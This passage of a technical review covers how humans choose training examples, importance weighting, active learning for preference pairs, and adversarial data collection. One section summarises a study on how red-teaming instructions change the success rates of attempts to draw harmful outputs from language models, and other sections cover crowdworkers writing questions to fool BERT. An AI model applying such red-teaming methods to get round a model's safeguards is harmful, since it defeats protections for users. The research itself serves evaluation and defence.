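| Human-led | TD | no limit | no limit |
| Computer-led | AL | AL | AL |
| Mixed | TD | TD + (AL − AL_B) | TD + AL |

AL is the number of labels an active learner needs on its own, and AL_B is the part it spends searching blindly for a first positive example. If the positives form an interval of width w on the line from 0 to 1, and the learner may have an error of ε, then

AL_B = 2/max(w, ε) and AL = AL_B + 2 log₂(2/ε).

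For an interval of width 0.01 and an error of 0.001, the blind search takes up to 200 labels, and finding the two ends takes another 22. An optimal teacher needs 4 examples. Mixed training takes at most 26 labels with a seed teacher and at most 226 with a naive teacher.

Human-led training can take any number of examples, because a person can keep giving obvious positives without ever showing where the positives end. The person can also stop too early. Mixed training needs at most twice as many examples as active learning. When an active learner finishes, its labelled examples form a teaching set, so the teaching dimension (TD) cannot exceed the number of examples active learning needs (AL).

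### Teaching a robot which prices to accept

Suh and colleagues then recruited 481 online workers to teach a robot which car prices were acceptable. Some taught a threshold, where prices ran from $10,000 to $30,000 and those up to $19,000 were acceptable. Others taught a range, where prices ran from $500 to $1,500 and those from $1,260 to $1,360 were acceptable. The instructions told them which kind of rule the robot would learn and asked for as few examples as possible. Two examples are enough for the threshold ($19,000 is acceptable, $19,001 is not), and four are enough for the range.

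These are the results for people who received no training in how to teach:

| | Threshold | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Labels a perfect teacher needs | 2 | 4 |
| Labels in computer-led training | 14 | 26 |
| Average labels in mixed training | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Human-led: taught optimally | 31.6% | 32.4% |
| Human-led: gave more than necessary | 29.0% | 8.1% |
| Human-led: stopped before the rule was determined | 39.5% | 59.5% |

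Many people who led the training stopped too early, even though they could write down the target rule exactly. Mixed training prevents this because the active learner keeps querying until only one rule fits the examples. It also ends training once the examples are sufficient. In human-led training, 20 people began with the two prices that exactly determined the threshold, but 8 of them went on to add more examples.

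The averages for mixed training combine two different groups. Half of the threshold teachers needed only 2 labels, so the others averaged about 11. In the range task, 12 of 31 people needed only 4 labels, and the rest averaged about 19. Even the imperfect teachers needed fewer labels on average than active learning alone.

These figures exclude 59 people who mislabelled at least one price, 46 of them in the range task. Across the experiment, 3.5% of labels were wrong, with an error rate of 4% when the algorithm chose the price and 2.2% when the person did. People also labelled much faster when the algorithm chose, at 17.3 labels a minute in the range task compared with 2.8 when they chose the prices themselves. Suh and colleagues suspect that people pay less attention to examples they did not choose. If this also holds for reviewers, they will mislabel randomly added prompts more often than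 the prompts they pick, and the random prompts often have the largest weights.

Using fewer labels did not save much time. In the range task, human-led sessions used far fewer labels than computer-led sessions but lasted 56.5 seconds on average, compared with 63 seconds.

The choices were also very uneven. Determining the threshold requires showing both $19,000 and $19,001, so all 23 of the 38 people who finished in human-led training picked those two prices out of 20,001. Ten uniform random draws would include a given price with a probability of 0.05%. This unevenness does no harm if the robot can learn only thresholds, but the chosen prices look nothing like a random sample.

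### Wrong beliefs about the learner

Some participants misunderstood what the robot could learn. Several people teaching the threshold also entered the lowest acceptable price, as if the robot were learning a range. Others added a typical price from the middle, and one person in a pilot study entered every acceptable price. Another marked the limits of the range and "hoped it figured it out".

This robot didn't need the extra examples, but a learner that always returns the smallest interval containing the positive examples would have needed an example at the lowest acceptable price. People who don't know how a learner works may therefore be right to give more examples than the theory requires.

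Suh and colleagues also tried to improve people's teaching. Showing them perfect teaching sets for other prices raised the share who taught optimally, and a step-by-step explanation with short quizzes raised it further in the range task. However, comments from some people who saw only the examples suggested that they were copying the pattern without understanding it.

Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, found larger problems with a harder concept. Their participants taught a robot to recognise a type of drawn face, such as an angry face, which was defined by its brows and mouth. The faces had 8 or 16 features with two settings each. If only r of the n features matter, a perfect teacher needs r + 2 examples, or n + 1 if that is smaller. The angry face takes four: one angry face, a second with every irrelevant feature changed, and two faces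 that each have one relevant feature wrong.

Only 17 of 80 people without guidance gave enough examples to determine the concept, and one of them did it with the minimum number. With step-by-step instructions, 41 of another 80 succeeded, 17 of them with the minimum. After that minimum number of examples, the robot could correctly classify 39% of all faces without the guidance and 82% with it. (The robot answered only when every remaining hypothesis agreed, so most of its failures were "not sure".)

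Even a clear rule was hard to follow. Of the 80 guided teachers, 57 reported no problems, although only 17 had followed the instructions perfectly. The difficult part was changing one relevant feature at a time while remembering the original face and which features they had already changed. An active learner can do this part itself. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2011), people gave the first two positive examples and then answered the learner's questions. All ten people in this condition taught the concept completely, with close to the minimum number of examples.

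Sixteen of the 80 unguided teachers in the face experiment said they had tested the robot as part of their strategy. Some people gave an example only after the robot had answered "not sure", so they were selecting on outcome without having been told to look for failures.

### Starting with the clearest examples

Teachers also have to decide what to show first. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (*How Do Humans Teach*, 2011) asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person could pick up with one hand. Participants first arranged photographs of objects along a ruler between a toothbrush and a building, and labelled each object as graspable or not. They then showed the robot as many of the photographs as they thought necessary. They did not know that the robot only followed movement with its gaze and learned nothing.

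Twenty people began with the object they considered most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with some other object. None began near the boundary, where the smallest teaching set lies. Most said afterwards that they had wanted to start with clear examples. The participants showed about eight objects on average.

Khan and colleagues sorted the sequences into three patterns. Fourteen people alternated between the extremes and gradually approached the boundary, and another fourteen worked roughly from one end of the scale to the other. Three people, all in the group that could explain their choices in ordinary language, showed only graspable objects. They may have thought an explanation made negative examples unnecessary, but a model trained only on the labelled examples would not receive one.

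Starting at the extremes can be sensible if the learner doesn't know which feature matters. Suppose the robot considers d features, only one of them relevant, and picks at random among the single-feature rules that fit the examples. The true threshold is 1/2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the teacher shows a positive example at a and a negative one at b. Rules based on the relevant feature still fit if their thresholds are between b and a. Rules based on irrelevant features may also fit by coincidence, and c is the total width of the threshold ranges they have left. Those rules are wrong half the time, so the expected error is

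((1/2 − b)² + (a − 1/2)² + c) / (2(a − b + c)).

This is smallest when

a = (√(c² + 2c) − c + 1)/2 and b = 1 − a.

With ten features, c averages 3 after two examples. A pair right at the boundary gives 50% error, because almost none of the remaining rules use the relevant feature. The best pair, at 0.06 and 0.94, reduces the error to 44%. Further examples quickly eliminate the coincidental rules, and the best fourth pair is at about 0.39 and 0.61. With only one feature, c is zero and the teacher should start at the boundary.

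This explanation fits the people who alternated between the extremes but does not account for the fourteen who worked along the scale. Khan and colleagues developed it after seeing the data, and they proposed testing it with objects that have no irrelevant features.

Cakmak and Thomaz saw a similar preference for typical examples when people taught a program to distinguish polar bears from other animals. Without guidance, people concentrated on a few typical polar bear photographs. People advised to vary their examples and include confusing ones spread their choices more evenly, and more of them chose photographs of other animals in snow. After five examples, the program was more accurate when taught by the advised group, although both groups eventually taught it almost perfectly.

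The program compared only colours. Many of the guided teachers chose a particular panda that looks like a polar bear to people but was not a borderline case for the program. A reviewer could make the same mistake by spending time on prompts that look difficult to a person but are easy for the model.

### Searching for rare examples

When a category is rare, the main difficulty is finding any examples of it. *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (Attenberg and Provost, 2009) describes work on software that keeps advertisements off objectionable web pages. Some categories make up only one page in 10,000, or even one in 10 million. The researchers compared having people label pages that an algorithm selected with having them search for examples of each category.

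Attenberg and Provost compared searching for examples with active learning on six text collections that had 20 to 200 ordinary documents for every rare one. Searching for equal numbers of rare and ordinary documents improved the classifier much faster than random sampling or either of two active learning methods. On a collection of newsgroup posts, searching and active learning were about equally cost-effective when finding an example cost eight times as much as labelling one. In Attenberg and Provost's experience, finding several hundred rare web pages cost only about twice as much per page as labelling.

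The advantage grew as the category became rarer. With 10,000 ordinary pages for every rare one, neither random sampling nor the usual active learning method reliably found even one rare page in 10,000 draws. When searching cost eight times as much, searching until progress slowed and then switching to active learning did better than either approach alone. This agrees with the theory of seed teachers, who spare the learner from having to search blindly.

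These experiments replaced human searchers with a program that drew documents at random from each category. Attenberg and Provost acknowledge that the way a real person searches, or the way the search engine works, could make some examples unlikely to turn up. They also report that filtering pages by chosen phrases creates an even stronger bias, which also affects the test data. A classifier can then do well on the test and still miss the kinds of pages that the filter missed.

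Their measure of success also does not show that over-sampling inflates probability estimates. They scored each classifier on how well it ranked rare documents above ordinary ones, and this score does not depend on how common the rare documents are. If ordinary documents outnumber rare ones by 100 to 1 and a classifier learns from equal numbers of both, it will overstate the odds that a document is of the rare kind by a factor of 100. A page with a 5% chance of being objectionable would get an estimate of 84%. Weighting by category would correct this in the simulation, which picked documents at random within each category, but it might not correct it for documents found by a real search.

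### How instructions change what red-teamers find

The participants in these experiments were trying to teach, whereas crowdworkers paid to fool a model are looking for its mistakes. Developers call this red-teaming when the aim is to find harmful behaviour. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and identified thirteen ways in which the instructions varied, including length, the risk named, the examples given and the time allowed. Some instructions asked for harmful behaviour of any kind, while others named a single risk and defined its subcategories. Time limits for people ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks.

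Feffer and colleagues then tested how much the instructions matter. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with people and rewrote each for three areas of harm (physical, psychological and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. For each version, an AI agent rather than a person generated 100 attempts, which the researchers used on five models. Of the resulting 22,500 simulated attempts, 20,812 were usable. Another AI model judged whether each attempt succeeded.

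| Property of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Risk named broadly / more narrowly / as one specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Naming a specific harm in the instructions lowered the success rate for physical harm and harm to autonomy, but the most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm. The main patterns also appeared when a stronger commercial model acted as attacker or target.

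The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker than the number of attempts suggests, because only two of the five original sets had examples and only two had definitions. The sets also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of either property. The results for area of harm and level of detail are more reliable because Feffer and colleagues assigned these themselves. In their statistical model, a typical change in the area of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as a typical change of target model (1.31).

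A developer could easily mistake the effect of new instructions for a change in the model. If the instructions for red-teaming include examples in the first round but not in the second, the success rate could fall from 21.7% to 14.4% without any improvement in the model.

The success rate also doesn't measure how varied the failures are. *RedTopic* (2025) reports that, among existing automated methods, those with the highest success rates tend to cover the fewest topics. Rewarding reviewers only for the number of failures they find could therefore reduce coverage.

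### Reviewers' selection rules in practice

People do not follow a standard rule for choosing examples that a developer could use to calculate weights. Their choices changed with the task and differed greatly between people on the same task, so weights estimated for one reviewer may not suit another.

Instructions can change which examples people choose, and the best evidence of this from people is the face experiment. For red-teaming of language models, the evidence from AI agents may not carry over to people, and Feffer and colleagues present their simulations as a reason to study people. Research on human teaching more broadly is also limited. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey of how to order training tasks, found very little research on how people design such sequences.

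Published reports of red-teaming rarely contain enough information to estimate how likely red-teamers were to choose a given prompt. Feffer and colleagues found that some reports include the full instructions, some withhold them to prevent misuse, and others do not describe them at all. Even full instructions would not give selection probabilities, and the thirteen properties in their review do not include a record of the prompts that red-teamers considered or discarded.

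Researchers can estimate selection probabilities when many people choose from the same pool, as in the graspability experiment, but only roughly. None of the 31 people started near the boundary. If each had a 9% chance of starting there, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that nobody did. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people choose such examples fairly uncommonly, which weights could correct, or never. Even this rough estimate is unavailable when reviewers write their own prompts.

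## Experiments on reweighting and active selection in neural networks

Weights based on exact selection probabilities correct the estimate of a model's loss, but training neural networks with them has often not produced better models.

### A line and an image classifier

Farquhar and colleagues tested reweighting with LURE, their exact weights for examples drawn from a fixed pool. When they fitted a straight line, weighting brought it close to the line they would have got by labelling the whole pool, even with few labelled points.

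They then trained a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a range of plausible values for each parameter, to recognise handwritten digits. It had about 80,000 parameters. Some digits were much rarer than others and some labels were wrong, which makes sampling bias more harmful. For a network trained beforehand, the weights removed the bias from the estimated loss without making the estimate noisier, as the theory predicts. But networks trained with the weights had slightly higher test loss and slightly lower accuracy than networks trained without them. Results were similar for images of clothing and for a dataset with equal numbers of each digit. The weights made little difference with another approximation to a Bayesian network.

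Farquhar and colleagues explain this by two biases with opposite signs. Suppose a network's true average loss is 0.30. Its training examples are unusually hard, which raises its average loss on them by 0.10, but it has also partly memorised their labels, which lowers that loss by 0.10. The two biases cancel, so the unweighted training loss is 0.30, the correct value. Weighting removes only the bias caused by the hard examples, which lowers the estimate to 0.20. In the digit experiment the two biases were about equally large. The straight line hardly overfitted, so it benefited from the weights.

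This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Adding the same amount to every model's loss would not change which model has the lowest loss, so the two totals cancelling doesn't explain why the unweighted network classified new images better. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that emphasising hard examples acts as improvised regularisation, meaning that it restrains overfitting. But on the clothing images, the weighted networks overfitted less by the researchers' own measure and still did slightly worse.

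The finding helps explain why active learning with neural networks had succeeded without corrections. Farquhar and colleagues looked at the 15 most-cited papers that followed up an influential method for images. Only two mentioned the bias, and neither corrected it. Farquhar and colleagues advised using weights in training when little overfitting is expected or the data are very unbalanced, and in nearly all cases when evaluating a finished model.

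### Why a network can ignore its weights

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, networks trained with more weight on dogs labelled more of the test images as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, the weights no longer had a clear relation to the share of images labelled as dogs.

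Byrd and Lipton trained nine networks from different random starting points for each of 17 weightings, then took a majority vote within each weighting. On average, 82% of the weightings agreed on the label of a test image. Networks with the same weighting but different starting points agreed 78% of the time. Majority voting removes some of the randomness, which inflates the 82%, but the weights evidently had little lasting effect.

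A logistic regression with two examples is enough to show the mechanism. It has to separate a negative example at x = 0 from a positive one at x = 1. Its score is k(x − t), where t is the threshold and k is how steeply the score rises. With weights w₀ and w₁, the loss is

w₀ × log(1 + e^(−kt)) + w₁ × log(1 + e^(−k(1 − t))).

Any threshold between 0 and 1 classifies both examples correctly. Raising k then always lowers the loss, so training never reaches a final value of k. When k is large, log(1 + e^(−z)) is almost equal to e^(−z), and the best threshold for a given k is

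t = 1/2 + ln(w₀/w₁) / (2k).

The weights push the threshold away from the heavier example, but the shift shrinks as k grows. The weights of 4.75 and 0.0625 from the 10,000-prompt example have a ratio of 76. If the negative example has the larger weight, the threshold moves as follows:

| Steepness k | Threshold t |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.502 |

In the limit, the threshold is halfway between the two examples, where a support vector machine would put it. Byrd and Lipton took their idea from a proof by Soudry and colleagues (2017) that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the support vector machine's boundary whenever a linear model can separate the data. That boundary depends on the positions of the nearest examples, not their weights.

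Choosing different examples still changes the final threshold. If the positive example were at 0.6 instead of 1, the threshold would be 0.3 for any weights. A reviewer's choice of examples can therefore affect the model in ways that reweighting cannot undo.

A large network can probably get all 100 of the reviewer's prompts right. Training then can't reduce some mistakes on those prompts at the expense of others, because there are none, although the network will still make mistakes in deployment. The 10,000-prompt example avoided this problem because both available models made mistakes.

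### Regularisation, early stopping and other losses

L2 regularisation can preserve the effect of the weights by penalising large parameters, which stops k from growing. In the two-example problem, a penalty of λk²/2 with λ at about 0.0004 holds k at 10 and the threshold at 0.72. A penalty about 300 times weaker lets k reach 20, which halves the threshold's shift.

Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation restored some of the importance weights' effect in real networks, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. They objected that the developer must then adjust the weights' effect through a seemingly unrelated setting. The importance weights specify how much each example should count, but their derivation gives no way to work out which penalty makes it count that much.

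*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the image experiment and again found that L2 regularisation preserved the effect of weighting and dropout did not. It also trained a linear model on overlapping classes that no linear boundary could separate. The weights still mattered at the end of that training, as the theory predicts for a model that cannot avoid some errors.

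Stopping training early also helps. In another of Byrd and Lipton's experiments, a network sorted images into ten classes, one of which counted for more in the test. Giving that class more weight during training improved the test score at first, but the benefit faded as training continued.

In the two-example problem, the fading is very slow. The gradient that increases k shrinks roughly as e^(−k/2), so k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Increasing k from 10 to 20 takes about 150 times as long as reaching 10. This gives a developer time to stop training, but the strength of the correction depends on when they stop.

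The loss function matters too, because the weights fade only if the loss on well-classified examples falls off fast enough. Suppose that for large z the loss fell as 1/z instead of e^(−z). The best threshold would then satisfy

t/(1 − t) = √(w₀/w₁).

This expression does not contain k, so with a ratio of 76 the threshold would stay at 0.90 however long training continued. With squared loss, by contrast, if a network can match every label exactly, the example weights cannot favour one perfect fit over another, as with a teaching set.

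### Whether short fine-tuning runs are affected

The effect of the weights fades even when training starts from a pretrained model. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. The weights changed its answers early on but mattered less with each epoch. However, they turned off weight decay, a form of regularisation similar to L2 that the standard recipe for BERT includes.

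In single-epoch fine-tuning, the model trains on each example once, and the example's weight scales that one update. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model this way, and changing the weights of its training examples changed its accuracy on one group of test items by 14 percentage points. About 5% of those examples also had their labels reversed, so weighting alone may not account for the whole change.

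A developer who makes many passes over 100 prompts from a reviewer is closer to the case that Byrd and Lipton studied. The developer can check whether the model already gets every training example right by a wide margin. If it does, further training will probably gradually reduce the effect of the importance weights.

### Choosing preference pairs for language models

Much recent work on active learning for language models concerns preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with a label for the better one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on these pairs by making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Human labels are expensive, so it helps to know which pairs to label.

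*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active selection with random choice on four models of up to 7 billion parameters. In each round, the current model wrote several responses to each prompt, an automated judge labelled some pairs of responses, and the model trained on the labelled pairs. The active method kept the prompts with the highest entropy, where the model's responses were least predictable. From these it took the pairs whose two responses differed most in the reward implied by the model's own probabilities.

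The researchers measured the share of responses that a judge preferred to those of the model before DPO. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random choice did better every time:

| Task and model | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |

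The results were more mixed with other judges, but active selection had no consistent advantage. It was also slower, taking 181 seconds for one cycle of selection and training, compared with 9 seconds for random choice.

Oh and colleagues did find one possible benefit of active selection. On the harmlessness task, some Gemma-2B models trained on random pairs lost much of their general ability. Their average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, while models trained on actively selected pairs hardly changed. This loss can be hard to notice from win rates. One Gemma-2B model ended up giving empty responses to all 16 prompts in a sample, while its win rate rose above 70%.

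The detailed results make this benefit less certain. Llama-3.2-3B also collapsed with random pairs on the harmlessness task, so the problem was not limited to one model. On the general-instruction task, active selection also led to collapses. With random pairs, average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, compared with three for active selection. Each combination had only three runs, and in most of these cases a single bad run could have caused the drop, so the difference may be due to chance.

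Random choice probably did well because the candidates were already good. The prompts came from datasets made for the task, and the responses came from the model being trained, so the model could learn from almost any pair. This was not true of the candidates in the search for objectionable web pages, so the experiment is weak evidence against searching for rare failures. It is better evidence against taking 20 times as long to choose among examples that are all relevant.

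### Studies that report gains

Active selection has done better on mathematics. In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) trained models on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and compared several ways of choosing which pairs to have checked. One model began at 23.5% accuracy. After four rounds it reached 34.6% with random choice and 39.4% with a rule that combines entropy with how strongly the model prefers one response. That rule appears similar to the one Oh and colleagues tested.

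One study's score measured a judge's taste, while the other's measured correctness on school-level problems, where each problem has a correct answer and the labels are reliable. The model trained on those problems also had far more to learn, since it got three-quarters of them wrong at first. Even so, on a set of competition problems, the same model did slightly better after one round with random selection than with any of the active methods.

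Xu and colleagues' method, CoAct, reached 43.6% on GSM8K. It has the model solve each problem several times and treats the most common answer as the preferred one. It sends problems to be checked when the answers differ, along with some problems whose answers match but which look unlike earlier problems the model solved correctly. The model then trains on most of the remaining problems using its own labels, so the gain does not come from selection alone.

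Their theory suggests how much the extra labels might help. With 1,000 checked pairs and 4,000 self-labelled pairs, of which 20% are wrong, the model's shortfall from the best possible performance should shrink by a factor of at least √(1 + 4 × 0.6²), or about 1.56. The calculation assumes the wrong labels are random. A model that repeatedly makes the same mistake breaks this assumption, so CoAct sends some confident answers to be checked.

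The selection rule itself may also explain part of the disagreement. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, look for pairs where it is still unclear which response is better. Their rule takes the pair with the largest value of

uncertainty − |estimated difference in reward|.

Suppose one pair has an estimated difference of 2.0 ± 1.0 and another has 0.1 ± 0.4. A method that only reduces uncertainty would label the first pair, although its better response is already clear. Zhao and Jun's rule gives the pairs values of −1.0 and 0.3, so it labels the second, which is nearly tied. Oh and colleagues' method did almost the opposite in its final step, selecting the pairs with the largest differences.

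In theory, the number of labels saved can be large. In an example with 100 unrelated comparisons, 99 have a reward difference of 1 and one has a difference of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reducing all uncertainties equally takes on the order of 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels. Zhao and Jun's rule soon stops selecting the easy comparisons and takes on the order of 100 + 1/0.1² = 200 labels.

On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, reward models trained on examples selected by the rule predicted held-out preferences better than models trained on examples chosen at random or by four other active methods. The rule's reward models also tended to pick better responses from sets of eight, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

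This was a much simpler learning problem than DPO. Zhao and Jun left the language model unchanged and trained only a linear scoring function on its internal representation of each response. Their theory also assumes that some linear function describes the preferences correctly. Under that assumption, training does not have to trade one kind of error for another, so over-sampling near-ties cannot lead a well-trained model to the wrong answer. The assumption may not hold for a reviewer's model.

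### Selection that exposes a judge's errors

Active selection can do harm when the labels come from a biased judge. Suppose an automated judge's estimate of the chance that people prefer the longer response is 10 percentage points too high on technical questions and 10 points too low on all others. If the two kinds are equally common, the errors cancel on average. If technical questions score as more informative under the selection rule and end up as 80% of the data, the estimates are on average 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points too high.

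Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, designed a selection rule to limit this problem. It favours comparisons that remain informative about human preferences after allowing for the judge's likely errors. They tested it with 17 automated judges on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare different models' responses. Like Zhao and Jun, they worked with fixed representations of the responses.

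| Selection rule | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Highest entropy | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Standard optimal design | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Du and colleagues' rule | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Regret here measures how far the behaviour implied by the learned rewards is from that implied by a reference model of human preferences. Choosing the comparisons with the highest entropy was worse than collecting no new labels. A reviewer who looks for the most confusing cases and has an automated judge label them could have the same problem.

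The table also shows how much the reported gain depends on the measure. The new rule reduced regret by 59% compared with random choice, but raised accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. Many preferences on the site are hard to predict from the responses, and a small improvement in the rewards may change behaviour without changing many predictions. Someone who looked only at accuracy would agree with Oh and colleagues that random choice is hard to beat.

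The rule also needs earlier data to estimate the judge's errors. In simulations with little such data, it did worse than a simpler rule that chose comparisons without accounting for those errors.

### Reweighting a reward model's training data

Wang and colleagues trained a reward model, which scores responses so that a language model can later learn to produce high-scoring ones. They kept all their training pairs and changed only how they used them. Reward models often favour long or heavily formatted answers. The benchmark RM-Bench measures this by presenting correct and incorrect responses in different styles. The correct response has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons and the plainer style in Hard ones.

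To find the weights, the researchers sampled slightly altered versions of the trained model and recorded how their losses varied together. If the versions that do well on a training pair also do well on Hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should reduce the loss on Hard comparisons. The researchers calculated this relationship for 74,508 pairs and chose weights meant to raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss. When a weight was negative, they swapped the pair's preferred and rejected responses. They then retrained the model from scratch.

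| Accuracy | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| One target per difficulty | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Separate targets for each subject | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

The researchers used RM-Bench both to calculate the weights and to test them. They also included a different benchmark, RewardBench 2, as a check, but it is only partly independent because they looked at its results when choosing their settings.

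Weights based only on the difference in length were much cruder. At the same overall strength, they raised Hard accuracy to 72.0% in a single run, but reduced Easy accuracy to 46.3% and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points.

Even the more careful weights had a serious side effect. RM-Bench includes harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. With one target per difficulty, accuracy on Easy comparisons for these questions fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. The method had treated these pairs as examples of the length bias and lowered their average weight to 0.27. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the fall from 44 points to 13 and kept the gain on Hard comparisons.

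Calculating the relations took about 2,000 hours on a high-end processor, but the researchers could reuse the resulting weights with other models. The weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a smaller model of the same family and by 13.6 in a larger one, but by only 2.8 in a model from another family. Van Tulder and Loog cite older active-learning studies in which examples selected with one classifier could not be reliably reused to train another, even a similar one. The gains within the family are therefore encouraging, but similar models won't necessarily benefit from the same weights.

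These are not importance weights, because they are not designed to restore deployment frequencies. Wang and colleagues note that people prefer the longer response in 56% to 63% of the pairs in open preference datasets. If comparisons like the Easy ones made up 60% of deployment and those like the Hard ones 40%, the weights with one target per difficulty would change average accuracy by 0.6 × (−14.0) + 0.4 × 14.2, a loss of about 2.7 points.

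A developer might still want them, because the reward model is used to train a language model. That training reinforces whatever raises the score, including unnecessary length. The language model's responses then become longer, so the reward model scores a different mix of responses from the one that importance weights would have restored.

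## Experiments that train on examples written to make a model fail

Active learners choose among examples that already exist, but a reviewer often writes new ones while watching how the model responds. In adversarial data collection, people are asked to write examples that a particular model answers wrongly. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups tested whether such examples make good training data. They used BERT and its contemporaries, which have at most a few hundred million parameters and choose a label or extract a phrase from a text instead of writing an answer. The results are now dated, but no later experiment appears to have compared human writers as carefully.

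### A randomised experiment

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, had 741 crowdworkers write questions about the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles. They randomly assigned the workers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, one tried to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, and one wrote questions without a model. Everyone worked from the same pool of passages and earned a base pay of $0.75 per five questions. Workers trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 for each success, so they could double their pay. Each group produced about 50,000 questions.

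Questions that fooled BERT differ from ordinary questions for two reasons: the writers were trying to fool it, and somebody then threw away the attempts that failed. To separate these effects, the researchers built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. Suppose two of the five adversarial questions about a passage fooled BERT. The passage then contributed:

- those two questions to the "fooling" set
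- two of the five adversarial questions, picked at random, to the "attempts" set
- two of the five questions written without a model, picked at random, to the "ordinary" set

All three sets therefore have the same number of questions about each passage. Any difference between the attempts set and the ordinary set comes from trying to fool the model, and any difference between the fooling set and the attempts set comes from keeping only the successes. But all three sets leave out passages on which nobody fooled BERT, so even the ordinary set over-represents passages that BERT found difficult.

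Kaushik and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, ten times on each set. These are its average exact-match scores, the share of questions it answered word for word:

| Training set | Questions that fooled BERT | All attempts | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling | 49.2% | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| Attempts | 48.0% | 70.3% | 72.5% |
| Ordinary | 42.9% | 67.0% | 74.4% |

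On ordinary questions, training on the fooling set instead of the ordinary set lowered scores by 6.5 points. Most of that loss, 4.6 points, came from discarding the questions that failed to fool the model, and the other 1.9 came from having people try to fool it. On questions that had fooled BERT, training on the fooling set raised scores by 6.3 points. Most of that gain, 5.1 points, came from having people try to fool the model, and the other 1.2 came from discarding the failures.

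The results were similar on test questions that other crowdworkers had written to fool other models. On three such test sets, RoBERTa scored 21.9%, 30.2% and 46.3% after training on the fooling set, and 21.3%, 31.3% and 48.0% after training on the attempts. After training on ordinary questions, it scored 12.8%, 20.0% and 40.0%. So even someone who cares only about adversarial inputs had little reason to discard the failed attempts.

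The effects were smaller when ELECTRA was the model to fool. RoBERTa then scored 75.8%, 76.5% and 77.3% on ordinary questions, in the same order but with only 1.5 points between the lowest and highest.

### Twelve outside datasets

The ordinary test questions came from the same crowdworkers as the ordinary training questions, which gives the ordinary training set an advantage. Kaushik and colleagues therefore also tested on 12 existing datasets, with questions about news stories, textbooks, biomedical papers and other material. RoBERTa scored higher on all 12 when trained on the attempts than when trained on the fooling set. Training on the ordinary set gave better results than the fooling set on 11 datasets and better results than the attempts on nine. The average scores were 43.9% for the ordinary set, 42.6% for the attempts and 38.0% for the fooling set, so most of the drop again came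 from keeping only the questions that fooled the model.

Training on the fooling set beat training on the ordinary set only on DROP, by 34.1% to 24.4%. DROP's questions also had to fool a model, so this is another case of adversarial training data helping on an adversarial test.

### What the workers stopped asking

Questions written to try to fool BERT were only slightly harder for it than ordinary ones. BERT answered 29.6% of them exactly, compared with 32.5% of the ordinary test questions. Keeping only the questions that fooled BERT lowered its score to zero, so this filtering was a far stronger form of selection than having writers try to fool it.

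Both steps changed what the questions were about. Of 1,130 ordinary validation questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 103 among the same number of attempts and 50 among the questions that fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at dates, so workers who noticed this had a reason to ask about something else. Questions beginning with "what" rose from 416 to 492 to 587 across the same three sets.

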